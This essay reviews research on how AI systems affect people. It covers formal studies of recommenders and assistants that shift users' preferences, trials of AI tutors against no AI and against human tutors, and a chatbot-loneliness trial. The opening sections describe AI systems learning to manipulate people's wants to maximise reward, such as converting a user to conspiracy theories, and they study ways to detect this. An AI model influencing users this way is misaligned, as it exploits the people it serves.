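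The figures are less reliable when the method has to estimate preferences, as it would with real people. In that case, it scored the long-term recommender at 2.05 by natural preferences, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one, so it may be more useful for choosing between two recommenders than for measuring how much either changes people. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation would be advantageous, so their results show that such shifts can happen and that the method can detect them, but not how common they are.

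Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned to non-personal topics, it fell from 20.2% to 19.0%. The second group shows roughly how preferences would have changed anyway, so personal conversation seems to have raised the share by about 13 percentage points.

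That group was also using ChatGPT every day, so the trial compares two kinds of AI use and has no group without AI. The two groups also differed by 11 points at the start, more than random assignment would usually produce. The analysis left out more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, which may have made the groups less alike. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found a clear difference, but what people say they would choose may not match whom they turn to.

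### Should the earlier or the later self judge?

Knowing how far someone's wants have shifted does not settle whether the shift was good for them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a formal model in which an AI's actions can change how a person evaluates things. In the paper, an AI influences someone's wants if those wants would probably have developed differently had the AI done nothing. The baseline is again inaction from the start, and the paper accepts that it can be hard to say what doing nothing would mean in practice.

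In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. It turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is worth +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises this total, scoring each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, therefore learns to convert him, although Bob would have hated the idea before the first exposure.

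Letting only the person's final self judge makes manipulation even easier. Alice asks an assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may work better than encouraging good habits. Alice then ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she approves of what the assistant did.

Deferring to the earlier self can trap people. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot, a chatbot that follows his initial values will encourage those patterns, even if he was about to question them himself. Deferring can also make people miserable. Derek, in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

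Comparing against the values a person would have developed without the AI avoids some of this, because it allows for natural growth. But a therapist or a teacher is supposed to improve on what would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which requires an AI's behaviour to be at least as good as inaction according to every self the person could become. This rule protects Bob, but in many cases only inaction satisfies it. They compare eight rules in all and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be practical.

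The difficulty may not have a mathematical solution. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a man who dreads exercise, is coaxed into it and comes to love it. Most people would then side with the later self. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform a person's values, and Richard Pettigrew, who proposes weighing the values of past, present and future selves together. An assistant that learns only from someone's history gives no weight to their future selves.

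Perhaps some apparent changes of mind should not count. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people judged in several sessions who should receive a kidney, and some considered fewer factors in later sessions. They may have changed their values or stopped thinking as carefully. How a change came about can matter too. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should not increase the factual errors that a person's wants depend on, which would give a reason to discount Bob's new tastes but not the exerciser's.

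Kanwal and Tran also suggest capping influence without first deciding which self is right. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a reference policy, add up the distance over time, and limit both the total and the change at any one step. The right reference depends on the setting, and in education it might be a human tutor. But because their measure compares averages, an AI that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could appear to have no influence.

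### Growth charts for thinking

A simpler way to allow for natural change in children is to compare them with others of the same age. *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, proposes looking into this for AI. "Cognitive stunting" here means that children may never fully develop skills such as critical thinking if AI does the effortful parts for them. American paediatricians have tracked height and weight against age norms since 1977. Slow growth gives the doctor a reason to look for a cause, but it is not itself a diagnosis.

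Some of the tools already exist. The NIH Toolbox, a set of tests from the US National Institutes of Health, has age norms for people from 7 to over 85 and companion tests for children aged 3 to 6. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study follows more than 10,000 young people, partly to establish standards for normal brain development. Brookings leaves open whether any existing test could provide a standard for thinking, as height-for-age does for growth. Such a test would presumably have to measure unaided performance.

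An age norm can reveal a problem that comparison with a child's starting score would miss. For example, a girl's score might stay at 50 for a year while others her age gain 10 points. Repeated tests are more informative than one because a fall from the 70th percentile to the 30th is more concerning than a steady score near the 30th, although some children will move that far because of illness or a bad day.

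None of this shows that AI was responsible. Brookings itself names social media, lack of sleep and lack of physical activity as other possible causes. Even a link between slow growth and heavy AI use could be due to confounding.

Comparing a person with a norm can also hide a real loss. Suppose a gifted boy would have gained 20 points in a year without AI but gains only 10 with it. The AI has reduced his gain by 10 points, yet his progress is exactly normal for his age. Another boy gains only 5 points with an AI tutor but would have gained 2 without it. A chart of normal progress would flag him, even though the AI has helped.

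## What do trials against no AI show about learning?

To find out whether an AI is responsible for a pupil's slow progress, researchers need to compare the pupil with similar pupils who learn without it. They have run dozens of such studies. People usually do better work while the AI is helping them. When tested without it, some groups that had used the AI score higher than the comparison group and others score lower.

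### Aided and unaided performance

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses Y for the output a person produces with whatever help they have, and K₀ and K₁ for what the person can do unaided before and after a period of AI use. Learning is the change ΔK = K₁ − K₀. The AI's effect on learning is ΔK with the AI minus ΔK without it, which is −4 points for Ruth.

Performance (Y) can go up while learning (ΔK) goes down. Psychologists have found that the effort of remembering a method, or of noticing and fixing a mistake, often makes learning last longer, even though it feels like an obstacle. An assistant that takes over this effort may therefore reduce how much a person learns.

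Fan describes a "stock–formation gap" in the evidence. AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, mostly with people using skills they already have (the "stock"). These records show what people asked for and got, but not what they could have done alone. Trials test unaided skill, but mostly in people who are still forming it, and rarely with more than about a thousand participants. In nearly half of a set of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further discussion. Some of those students were presumably avoiding work they needed to practise, and others may have been checking an answer, but nobody tested them afterwards.

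A few learning platforms have scores from both supervised and unsupervised work. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes one where students used to get about 80% of certain maths word problems right on supervised placement tests. After ChatGPT came out, this fell to about 60%, while scores on the same type of problem rose in unsupervised work. Scores on graphing problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot, did not fall. The graphing problems are a rough comparison group, because a general decline in maths after the pandemic would probably have lowered those scores too. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised work would have thought students were improving.

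Fan sorts studies into three tiers by what the researchers randomised. In the first tier, they randomised the kind of help, such as answers or hints. In the second, they randomised access to an AI and let people use it as they liked. In the third, they randomised nothing. A second-tier trial can show how access affected the average student, but not that asking for explanations is better than asking for answers, because the students who ask for explanations might have learned more anyway.

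### Trials in which unaided scores fell

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the main first-tier trial, with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. Fan reports that the ordinary chatbot raised performance on the practice problems by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the no-AI group on an exam taken without AI. The version with hints raised practice performance by 127%, but its users did about as well in the exam as the no-AI group, with no detectable gain. The hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the loss seen with the ordinary chatbot.

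Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The Turkish students' loss was the same percentage, but the match is misleading because the loss was 0.74 SD for the engineers and only 0.19 SD for the students. Kraft warns that small, tightly controlled studies tend to produce larger effects than ordinary schooling does, and that warning applies here.

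Such a loss can appear within a single short session. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total, in sessions of about 15 minutes, and reported them in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, 354 American adults worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57%, against 74% in the comparison group, and skipped 20%, against 11%. Nobody lost money by guessing wrong, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

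This experiment had a flaw that made the effect look larger. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions at all. But people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the comparison group, so the comparison group ended up with fewer weak students.

The second experiment, with 667 people, based exclusions on a short test taken before the AI appeared, and exclusion rates were then nearly equal between the groups. The gap in unaided scores shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension. Liu, Christian and colleagues conclude from the series that AI help lowers both later performance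 and persistence. The evidence looks firmer for performance than for persistence, at least with fractions.

Even 0.20 SD is a lot for a quarter of an hour, but the harm from a year of AI use wouldn't necessarily be hundreds of times as large. The comparison group had just practised a dozen fraction problems, and many people in the AI group had not. Much of the gap may come from missed practice that they could make up the next day.

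In a trial with 120 students, Barcaui (2025) waited longer before testing, giving a surprise test after 45 days. Students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Fan places this trial in the second tier, so it shows that having the chatbot made a lasting difference, but not which way of using it caused that difference.

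### A trial in which they rose

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the computer labs offered a ChatGPT account, and the other half forbade AI but allowed web searches. Supervisors watched both groups. Everyone then took a five-question test and came back about a week later for a ten-question test and a second essay, all without help.

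Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, where the comparison group averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead on a second, longer test. Both gaps equal 0.27 SD because scores on the second test were less spread out. The AI group's first essays were only slightly better than the comparison group's, and the difference could have been due to chance. Their second essays, which they wrote alone, were clearly better in style and relevance.

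Only about two-thirds of the students given access to ChatGPT used it. If having an account made no difference to the rest, the whole effect came from the users, and dividing the overall effect of 0.27 SD by 0.67 gives an average of about 0.40 SD among them. Researchers often make this adjustment, but the result is reliable only if that assumption holds.

Students in the trial's AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to cheat on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to a third of the initial gain. The gains also differed by score on the SAT, the American college admission test. Students in the bottom quarter gained 0.06 SD and those in the third quarter gained 0.40 SD, but these figures are imprecise because the groups were small.

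A more basic limitation is that participants spent about the same time learning with AI as without it. When they had AI, they spent less of that time drafting and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes an essay in half the time may spend the rest of the evening on something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore say that their result does not mean widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

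### A tutor that few students opened

The University of Maryland ran a much larger trial throughout the autumn 2025 semester. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in subjects from maths to the humanities. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose who in each group would add the university's Virtual Study Assistant to the course website. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o that looked up its answers in materials the instructor had selected. Fifteen instructors got it and the other 15 taught as usual.

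Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor. Across all courses they were 0.29 SD lower, but this result is less certain because chance would produce a gap that large between 5% and 10% of the time if the tutor had no effect. The abstract of the first version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), gave only the 0.37 SD figure for grades. Students with the tutor were also active on the course website on fewer days, by 0.51 SD, and their recorded participation there, which includes quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

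These effects are very large by Kraft's standard for education programmes. But only about 15% of the students who had the tutor ever used it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that a tool used so little should have almost no average effect. If the harm fell only on users, the adjustment from the Middlebury trial, dividing 0.29 or 0.37 by 0.15, gives a loss of about 2 to 2.5 SD per user, enough to take an average student nearly to the bottom of the class. It is hard to believe that one or two sessions with a chatbot could do this.

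The harm apparently extended to students who had access to the tutor but never used it, according to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*. Having the tutor may have changed the course for everyone, for instance if instructors expected it to handle questions and put less effort into discussions. Users reported asking their instructors fewer questions than non-users in the same classes, but that can't explain why the non-users did worse.

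Alternatively, the groups of instructors may have differed to begin with. The researchers randomly assigned instructors rather than students, so the trial is closer in size to one with 30 participants than 2,379. A few strict markers or unpopular early-morning classes in one group could produce a sizeable gap. Comparing sections of the same course reduces this problem but leaves even fewer instructors to compare. A final grade also depends partly on who marks the work, unlike a score on a common supervised test.

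Although the chatbot was called a tutor, it answered questions directly by default. It also had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors finished the semester with that mode switched on. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Whatever lowered the grades, the trial provides little evidence about patient, step-by-step tutoring by an AI.

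The trial also did not compare AI with no AI, because students in all 30 instructors' classes could use ChatGPT or any other chatbot. Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the researchers pointed this out themselves. The counterfactual baseline was the same course with the same access to commercial AI, but without the university's tutor. If relying on ChatGPT had set every student on campus back by half an SD, the trial could still have found an effect of zero, because the loss would have been the same in both groups. And if a student switched from ChatGPT to the university's tutor, the trial would be comparing two AIs.

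This baseline was sensible for the university, which was deciding whether to turn the tutor on for all its students, but it is the wrong one for a parent who wants to know what AI is doing to students. The university's provost told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has held off on a wider release. *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* describes the university's plan to also follow students' learning over the longer term, which would be more informative than one semester's grades.

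Smaller university studies have mostly not found such losses. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a similar chatbot in an introductory marketing course and found no significant differences in performance or interest. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor who writes as rojasc describes a semester when one section of a class could use AI and the morning section could not. The section with AI did no better on supervised exams but took part more in class, the reverse of Maryland's result. With only two sections, though, the effect of AI can't be separated from any differences between students who choose mornings and students who don't.

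### Heavier users against lighter users

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor that can talk, type and draw on a virtual whiteboard. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes its use by 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona during the 2025–26 school year. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end maths test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. The organisation that commissioned the study equated this with three extra months of learning.

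The two results don't really conflict, because the Goblins study did not assign anyone to use Goblins. Its baseline is pupils who happened to use it less, so the study can't show that Goblins caused the gain. Pupils who keep solving two problems a week may be keener on maths. But teachers were advised to use Goblins with struggling pupils, which could have hidden some of the benefit.

About half the pupils reached two problems a week, which shows that children will use an AI tutor when their teachers set work on it. The Maryland trial could not show this. A randomised trial with the same level of use would be much more useful than either study, and the commissioning organisation hopes to fund one.

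### Why the results point in different directions

The comparison groups in these trials did quite different things:

| Trial | What the comparison group had | Outcome | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | The same maths practice, no AI | Unaided exam | −0.19 SD with the ordinary chatbot |
| Shen and Tamkin | The same library to learn, no AI | Quiz | −0.74 SD |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second experiment | The same fractions and three worked examples | Three problems straight afterwards | −0.20 SD |
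| Barcaui | Traditional study | Surprise test after 45 days | −11 percentage points |
| Contractor and Reyes | The same time, with web search | Test a week later | +0.27 SD |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | The same course and any other AI | Final grade | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |

Differences in the comparison can change the sign of a result by themselves. A World Bank trial in Nigeria, by De Simone and colleagues (2025), gave secondary-school pupils after-school English sessions in which teachers guided them through work with Microsoft Copilot. Contractor and Reyes put the gains from this trial and one other teacher-guided programme at 0.21 to 0.26 SD. But the comparison pupils in Nigeria had no after-school sessions, so the gain includes the effect of extra hours of English with a teacher. The trial shows that the whole package worked. To find out what Copilot added, the researchers would have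 needed a third group with the same sessions and no AI. (Trials that set AI against human teaching answer a different question again.)

The choice of baseline can't explain everything, because the Turkish and Middlebury trials both used a fairly clean no-AI baseline and got opposite results. A likelier explanation for that difference is whether the learner or the AI did the practice. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments, which averaged a gain of 0.18 SD. Losses often came from settings where the AI could do the exercises for the learner, and gains from settings where it acted as a coach. Someone learning to add fractions needs to practise, and a chatbot that supplies the answers takes that practice away, but someone can still learn what carbon capture is by having a chatbot explain it.

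The Turkish trial supports this explanation best, because Bastani and colleagues randomised the kind of help and the loss largely disappeared when the AI gave hints. Fan cites another first-tier trial, in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 SD on most of the skills measured.

Most of the other evidence for it is weaker. In the Middlebury trial, students who had ChatGPT explain things kept their gains after a week, while those who had it write for them lost their essay gains. In the second fractions experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, against 76% for those who asked for hints. But people chose these habits themselves. The 37 people who had the AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the comparison group's 77%. The AI is unlikely to explain their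 higher score, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. Yet the short test beforehand found no significant difference between the groups. If it missed their advantage, it could also have missed one among those who asked for hints.

Making students work harder before an AI helps them is not always better. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam with a textbook. Access raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students who received only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than students who were told what to fix, possibly because beginners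 don't know enough to use a hint.

### The evidence as a whole

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November, Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 papers on AI in education that can support claims about cause, up from 20 in its March review. The new papers are randomised trials and other designs meant to isolate cause, published up to June 2026, so the Maryland and Goblins results came too late to be included. Five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools, while the March review had none. The reviewers still call the evidence sparse and warn against applying it to American schools in general.

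The number of studies is a poor guide to their quality. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects they were testing for. Small studies mostly get noticed when they happen to find a large effect, which inflates the average of published results. A continually updated analysis of AI in maths education found signs of this bias, along with an average gain of 0.42 SD and a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72.

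One influential average later collapsed. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* that pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT in education and reported a gain in learning performance of 0.867 SD. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 81st, and it is more than eight times the median effect that Kraft found for education programmes. Readers opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month, and researchers later cited it more than 500 times.

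In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic (2025) reexamined Wang and Fan's data. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*, they found that the analysis included a retracted study, mislabelled studies and studies too small to trust. Many of the studies did not handle confounding properly. Even with the data taken at face value, Wang and Fan's own chart suggested an average closer to 0.5 than 0.867.

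The journal retracted the paper in April 2026 (University of Edinburgh, *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education*, 2026). In the retraction notice, the editor cited discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis and said that Wang and Fan had not replied to the journal (quoted in 404 Media, *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026). Ben Williamson, who researches digital education at Edinburgh, had doubted the paper from the start because ChatGPT was two and a half years old when the paper came out, which left very little time for dozens of teams to run careful trials and publish them.

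## Does the verdict change when the comparison is a human being?

An AI tutor that improves on studying alone may still be worse than a human tutor. The comparison depends a good deal on how effective the human tutor is, and for forty years the best-known estimate of what human tutors achieve was much too high.

### How much a human tutor adds

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 98th. An AI tutor that raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations would look like a failure by comparison, even though that is a large gain for an education programme.

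Almost all of Bloom's evidence came from two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, reread their dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils to a tutor, an ordinary class, or a class with extra quizzes and feedback, and taught them probability or cartography for three weeks. The tutored pupils did finish two standard deviations ahead of the ordinary class.

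But the tutored pupils who did badly on a quiz also got corrections and then a second quiz, which added about an hour of teaching a week. A class that had the extra quizzes and feedback but no tutors finished 1.1 SD ahead of the ordinary class. That leaves about 0.9 SD of the tutored pupils' lead for the tutors, who had also received special training. The final test covered only the topic of those three weeks, which was new to the pupils. Von Hippel cites a 1982 meta-analysis in which tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers, but by only 0.27 SD on standardised ones.

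The effects of human tutoring also shrink as programmes grow. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among trials that resembled large American programmes judged by standardised tests, the average was 0.21 SD for programmes serving 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those serving 1,000 or more. According to CommonWealth Beacon, a Nashville programme that enrolled nearly 7,000 pupils produced modest gains in reading and none in maths.

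Kraft and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Larger programmes have more pupils per tutor, give each pupil less tutoring, and often carry out their plans less well. As they expand, they may also take in pupils who benefit less. Small programmes tend to select pupils who are similar to one another, which by itself inflates an effect measured in standard deviations.

"A human tutor" is about as vague a comparison as "the AI". Education Next describes four large school districts that bought private tutoring for disadvantaged pupils between 2008 and 2012. Pupils got about half an hour a week on average, and only those in Chicago gained anything, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). Some Chicago high schools later brought in Saga, a programme with daily 45-minute sessions and two pupils per tutor, which raised maths scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD. An AI tutor that raised scores by 0.10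 SD would do better than Chicago's earlier tutors but worse than Saga's.

### Computer tutors before chatbots

Some computer programs taught almost as well as human tutors before chatbots existed. In *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, VanLehn (2012) reported the averages from his 2011 review. Compared with no tutoring, human tutors raised scores by 0.79 SD, programs that gave feedback on each step of a problem by 0.76 SD, and programs that checked only the final answer by 0.31 SD.

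Subtracting 0.76 from 0.79 suggests that human tutors were ahead of the step-by-step programs by only 0.03 SD, but in direct comparisons they were ahead by an average of 0.21 SD. The estimates can differ because the 0.79 and the 0.76 came from different sets of experiments, with different students, different tests and different versions of "no tutoring". Only three of the ten direct comparisons were statistically reliable, so the 0.21 is uncertain too. Direct comparison is still the better kind of evidence, and the same caution applies to subtracting a chatbot's effect in one trial from a tutor's effect in another.

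A small gap is less surprising given what tutors do. According to VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, the typical tutor seldom works out what a student has misunderstood and rarely uses sophisticated strategies. Students don't ask much either. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students asked only about three substantial questions an hour. Tutors who had worked with the same student for a long time were no more effective than tutors who kept changing students, which counts against the idea that a human tutor's advantage comes from knowing the student.

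### AI and human teaching in the same trial

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes, where students work on problems instead of just listening, in an undergraduate physics course at Harvard. They used a randomised crossover design, so each student learned both ways, one after the other. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students learned more with the AI, in less time, and reported more engagement and motivation. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) adds that these were immediate gains from a deliberately designed tutor. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) says the developers had given the tutor a prompt rich in course content.

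The trial is good evidence that a carefully prepared AI can beat a good class, but not that it can beat a tutor. A student alone with an AI gets individual answers and can set the pace, while a class has to move together. A human tutor offers the same advantages, so the trial can't separate the effect of having an AI from the effect of one-to-one help.

A British trial did use human tutors. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online maths platform, worked with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools and reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive prewritten hints and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. For each tutoring session, the platform then chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, an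 AI model trained for teaching. The table shows how often pupils then succeeded:

| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row comes closest to measuring unaided performance, and in it the AI sessions did 10 percentage points better than hints and 5.5 points better than human tutors. The advantage over hints is secure, but the one over human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to +12.4 points.

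In the AI sessions, a qualified teacher read every message that LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it. The teachers approved about three-quarters of the drafts without changes. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after pupils had lost patience. Without supervision, some of those pupils might have given up. The trial therefore compared teachers who had an AI's drafts with teachers who had none.

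Choosing the tutor afresh for each session made the trial efficient, but the same pupil could then have LearnLM on one question and a person on the next. The LearnLM team accepts that the trial can't isolate the cumulative effect of either. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from the AI. If they used these in their own sessions, the gap would have looked smaller than it was.

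The largest direct comparison, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, September 2026), tested 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, on questions modelled on the GRE, an American exam for admission to postgraduate study. Everyone took a test, spent an hour in their assigned condition and took a second test without help. They were assigned a human tutor by video call, one of 13 AI tutors by typed chat, or videos unrelated to the exam.

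The AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the unrelated videos did, or about 0.38 SD. They were 0.58 points behind human tutors, with a plausible range from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead. That whole range is within the margin of 4.09 points, or 0.25 SD, that Northcutt and colleagues had set for calling the two equivalent. The margin is generous, since Kraft counts 0.20 SD as a large effect in education, but the result also held with a margin of 0.20 SD. It held for the maths questions alone but not for the verbal questions, where human tutors were ahead of the AI average in all three areas.

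So the same AI tutors look very good compared with an hour of irrelevant videos but unremarkable compared with a person, except that they cost far less. Northcutt and colleagues price human tutoring at $75 an hour, or $4.81 for each percentage point gained, and one AI tutor at about half a cent a point. They attribute the whole rise in scores from the first test to the second to the tutor. Students who had no tutor apparently improved as well, and if only the gain beyond theirs counts, a human tutor costs roughly $11 a point, still much more than the AI.

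The comparison has weaknesses. One group talked and the other typed, so it tested two media as well as two kinds of tutor. The researchers also analysed far fewer transcripts of human sessions (135) than of AI sessions (1,971). And they dropped sessions that participants didn't finish or put little effort into, which could make the groups less alike if this removed more people from one group than the other.

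Dropping those sessions also matters because of engagement. VanLehn thinks engagement may be the most important factor in whether classroom teaching works, and that human tutors are especially good at maintaining it. A human tutor has little chance to show this in a one-hour study of people who have agreed to stay for the whole session. Over a school year, a pupil can ignore an AI tutor much more easily than a person who is expecting them. At the University of Maryland, about 85% of students never opened their AI tutor. Human tutors may therefore have a larger advantage over months than over an hour.

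Even for physical skills, human experts don't always teach better than an AI. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials, with 281 medical students in total, that each compared an AI tutor, a human expert and a control group. In one trial, students performed better with the AI than with the human expert. In another, there was no significant difference between the two.

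### An AI that helps the tutor

Schools can also combine human and AI tutoring. Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that suggests replies to human tutors while they teach, and the pupil never sees it. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested it in a chat-based maths programme in the southern United States, with 783 tutors and about a thousand pupils from third to sixth grade. They randomly gave half of the tutors access for the last seven weeks of the school year. The baseline was the same tutoring without the tool, so the trial measured what the AI added to human tutoring.

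Pupils whose tutor had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short quiz at the end of a lesson. The gain was up to 9 points for pupils of the tutors the company had rated lowest. The tool seems to have helped weaker tutors teach more like stronger ones by asking more questions and giving less empty praise. An AI could therefore be worth much more beside a mediocre tutor than beside an excellent one.

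Wang and colleagues had planned to measure the effect on end-of-year test scores but couldn't, because pupils took whichever tutor was free when they logged in, and many moved between tutors with and without the tool. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would add 0.024 SD, which is tiny, though it costs only about $20 per tutor a year. Neither this trial nor Eedi's shows how the pupils would have done with the AI alone.

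### A stranger or a companion chatbot

For loneliness, one trial found a clearer difference between human and AI. At the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have just left their friends and families. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI companion called Sam or wrote one sentence a day about their life. (Trials that compare companion chatbots only with other uses of AI, or with going without, are a separate body of work.)

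Li's team tried to make the chatbot, Sam, an ideal friend. Sam remembered earlier conversations, listened, and encouraged the student, and the team's analysis of the messages found it more empathetic than the human partners. But Sam reduced loneliness no more than the daily sentence did. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

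The students who wrote a sentence a day in a journal show that loneliness can fall by 2% without a chatbot. Without that group, a developer could have cited the 2% fall as evidence that Sam reduces loneliness. The human group shows that two weeks is long enough to change how lonely someone feels, which readers would probably have doubted from the other results alone.

The verdict also depends on which outcome is measured. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing their sentence. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, an interview with Hepburn, Li compared the chatbot to a painkiller. She also said that when the team left the chat rooms open for another week, a third of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and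 3% of those with a journal.

The human partners differed from Sam in more than being human. They had met briefly face to face in the laboratory before they started texting. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) lists this head start among the study's limitations. They were also going through the same upheaval and could invite each other to things, and about a third of them exchanged contact details. These differences are confounds for a psychologist who wants to know whether words comfort people less when they come from a machine, but they are also a large part of a fellow student's value, which matters to a university deciding what to offer new students.

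Texting a person can also help that person. If two students feel less lonely because they text each other, and one switches to a chatbot, the other loses that benefit. A study that measures only the chatbot's user would miss this loss. Li's team found that students showed much less empathy to the chatbot Sam than to a human partner, and they suspect that giving support helps people feel less alone.

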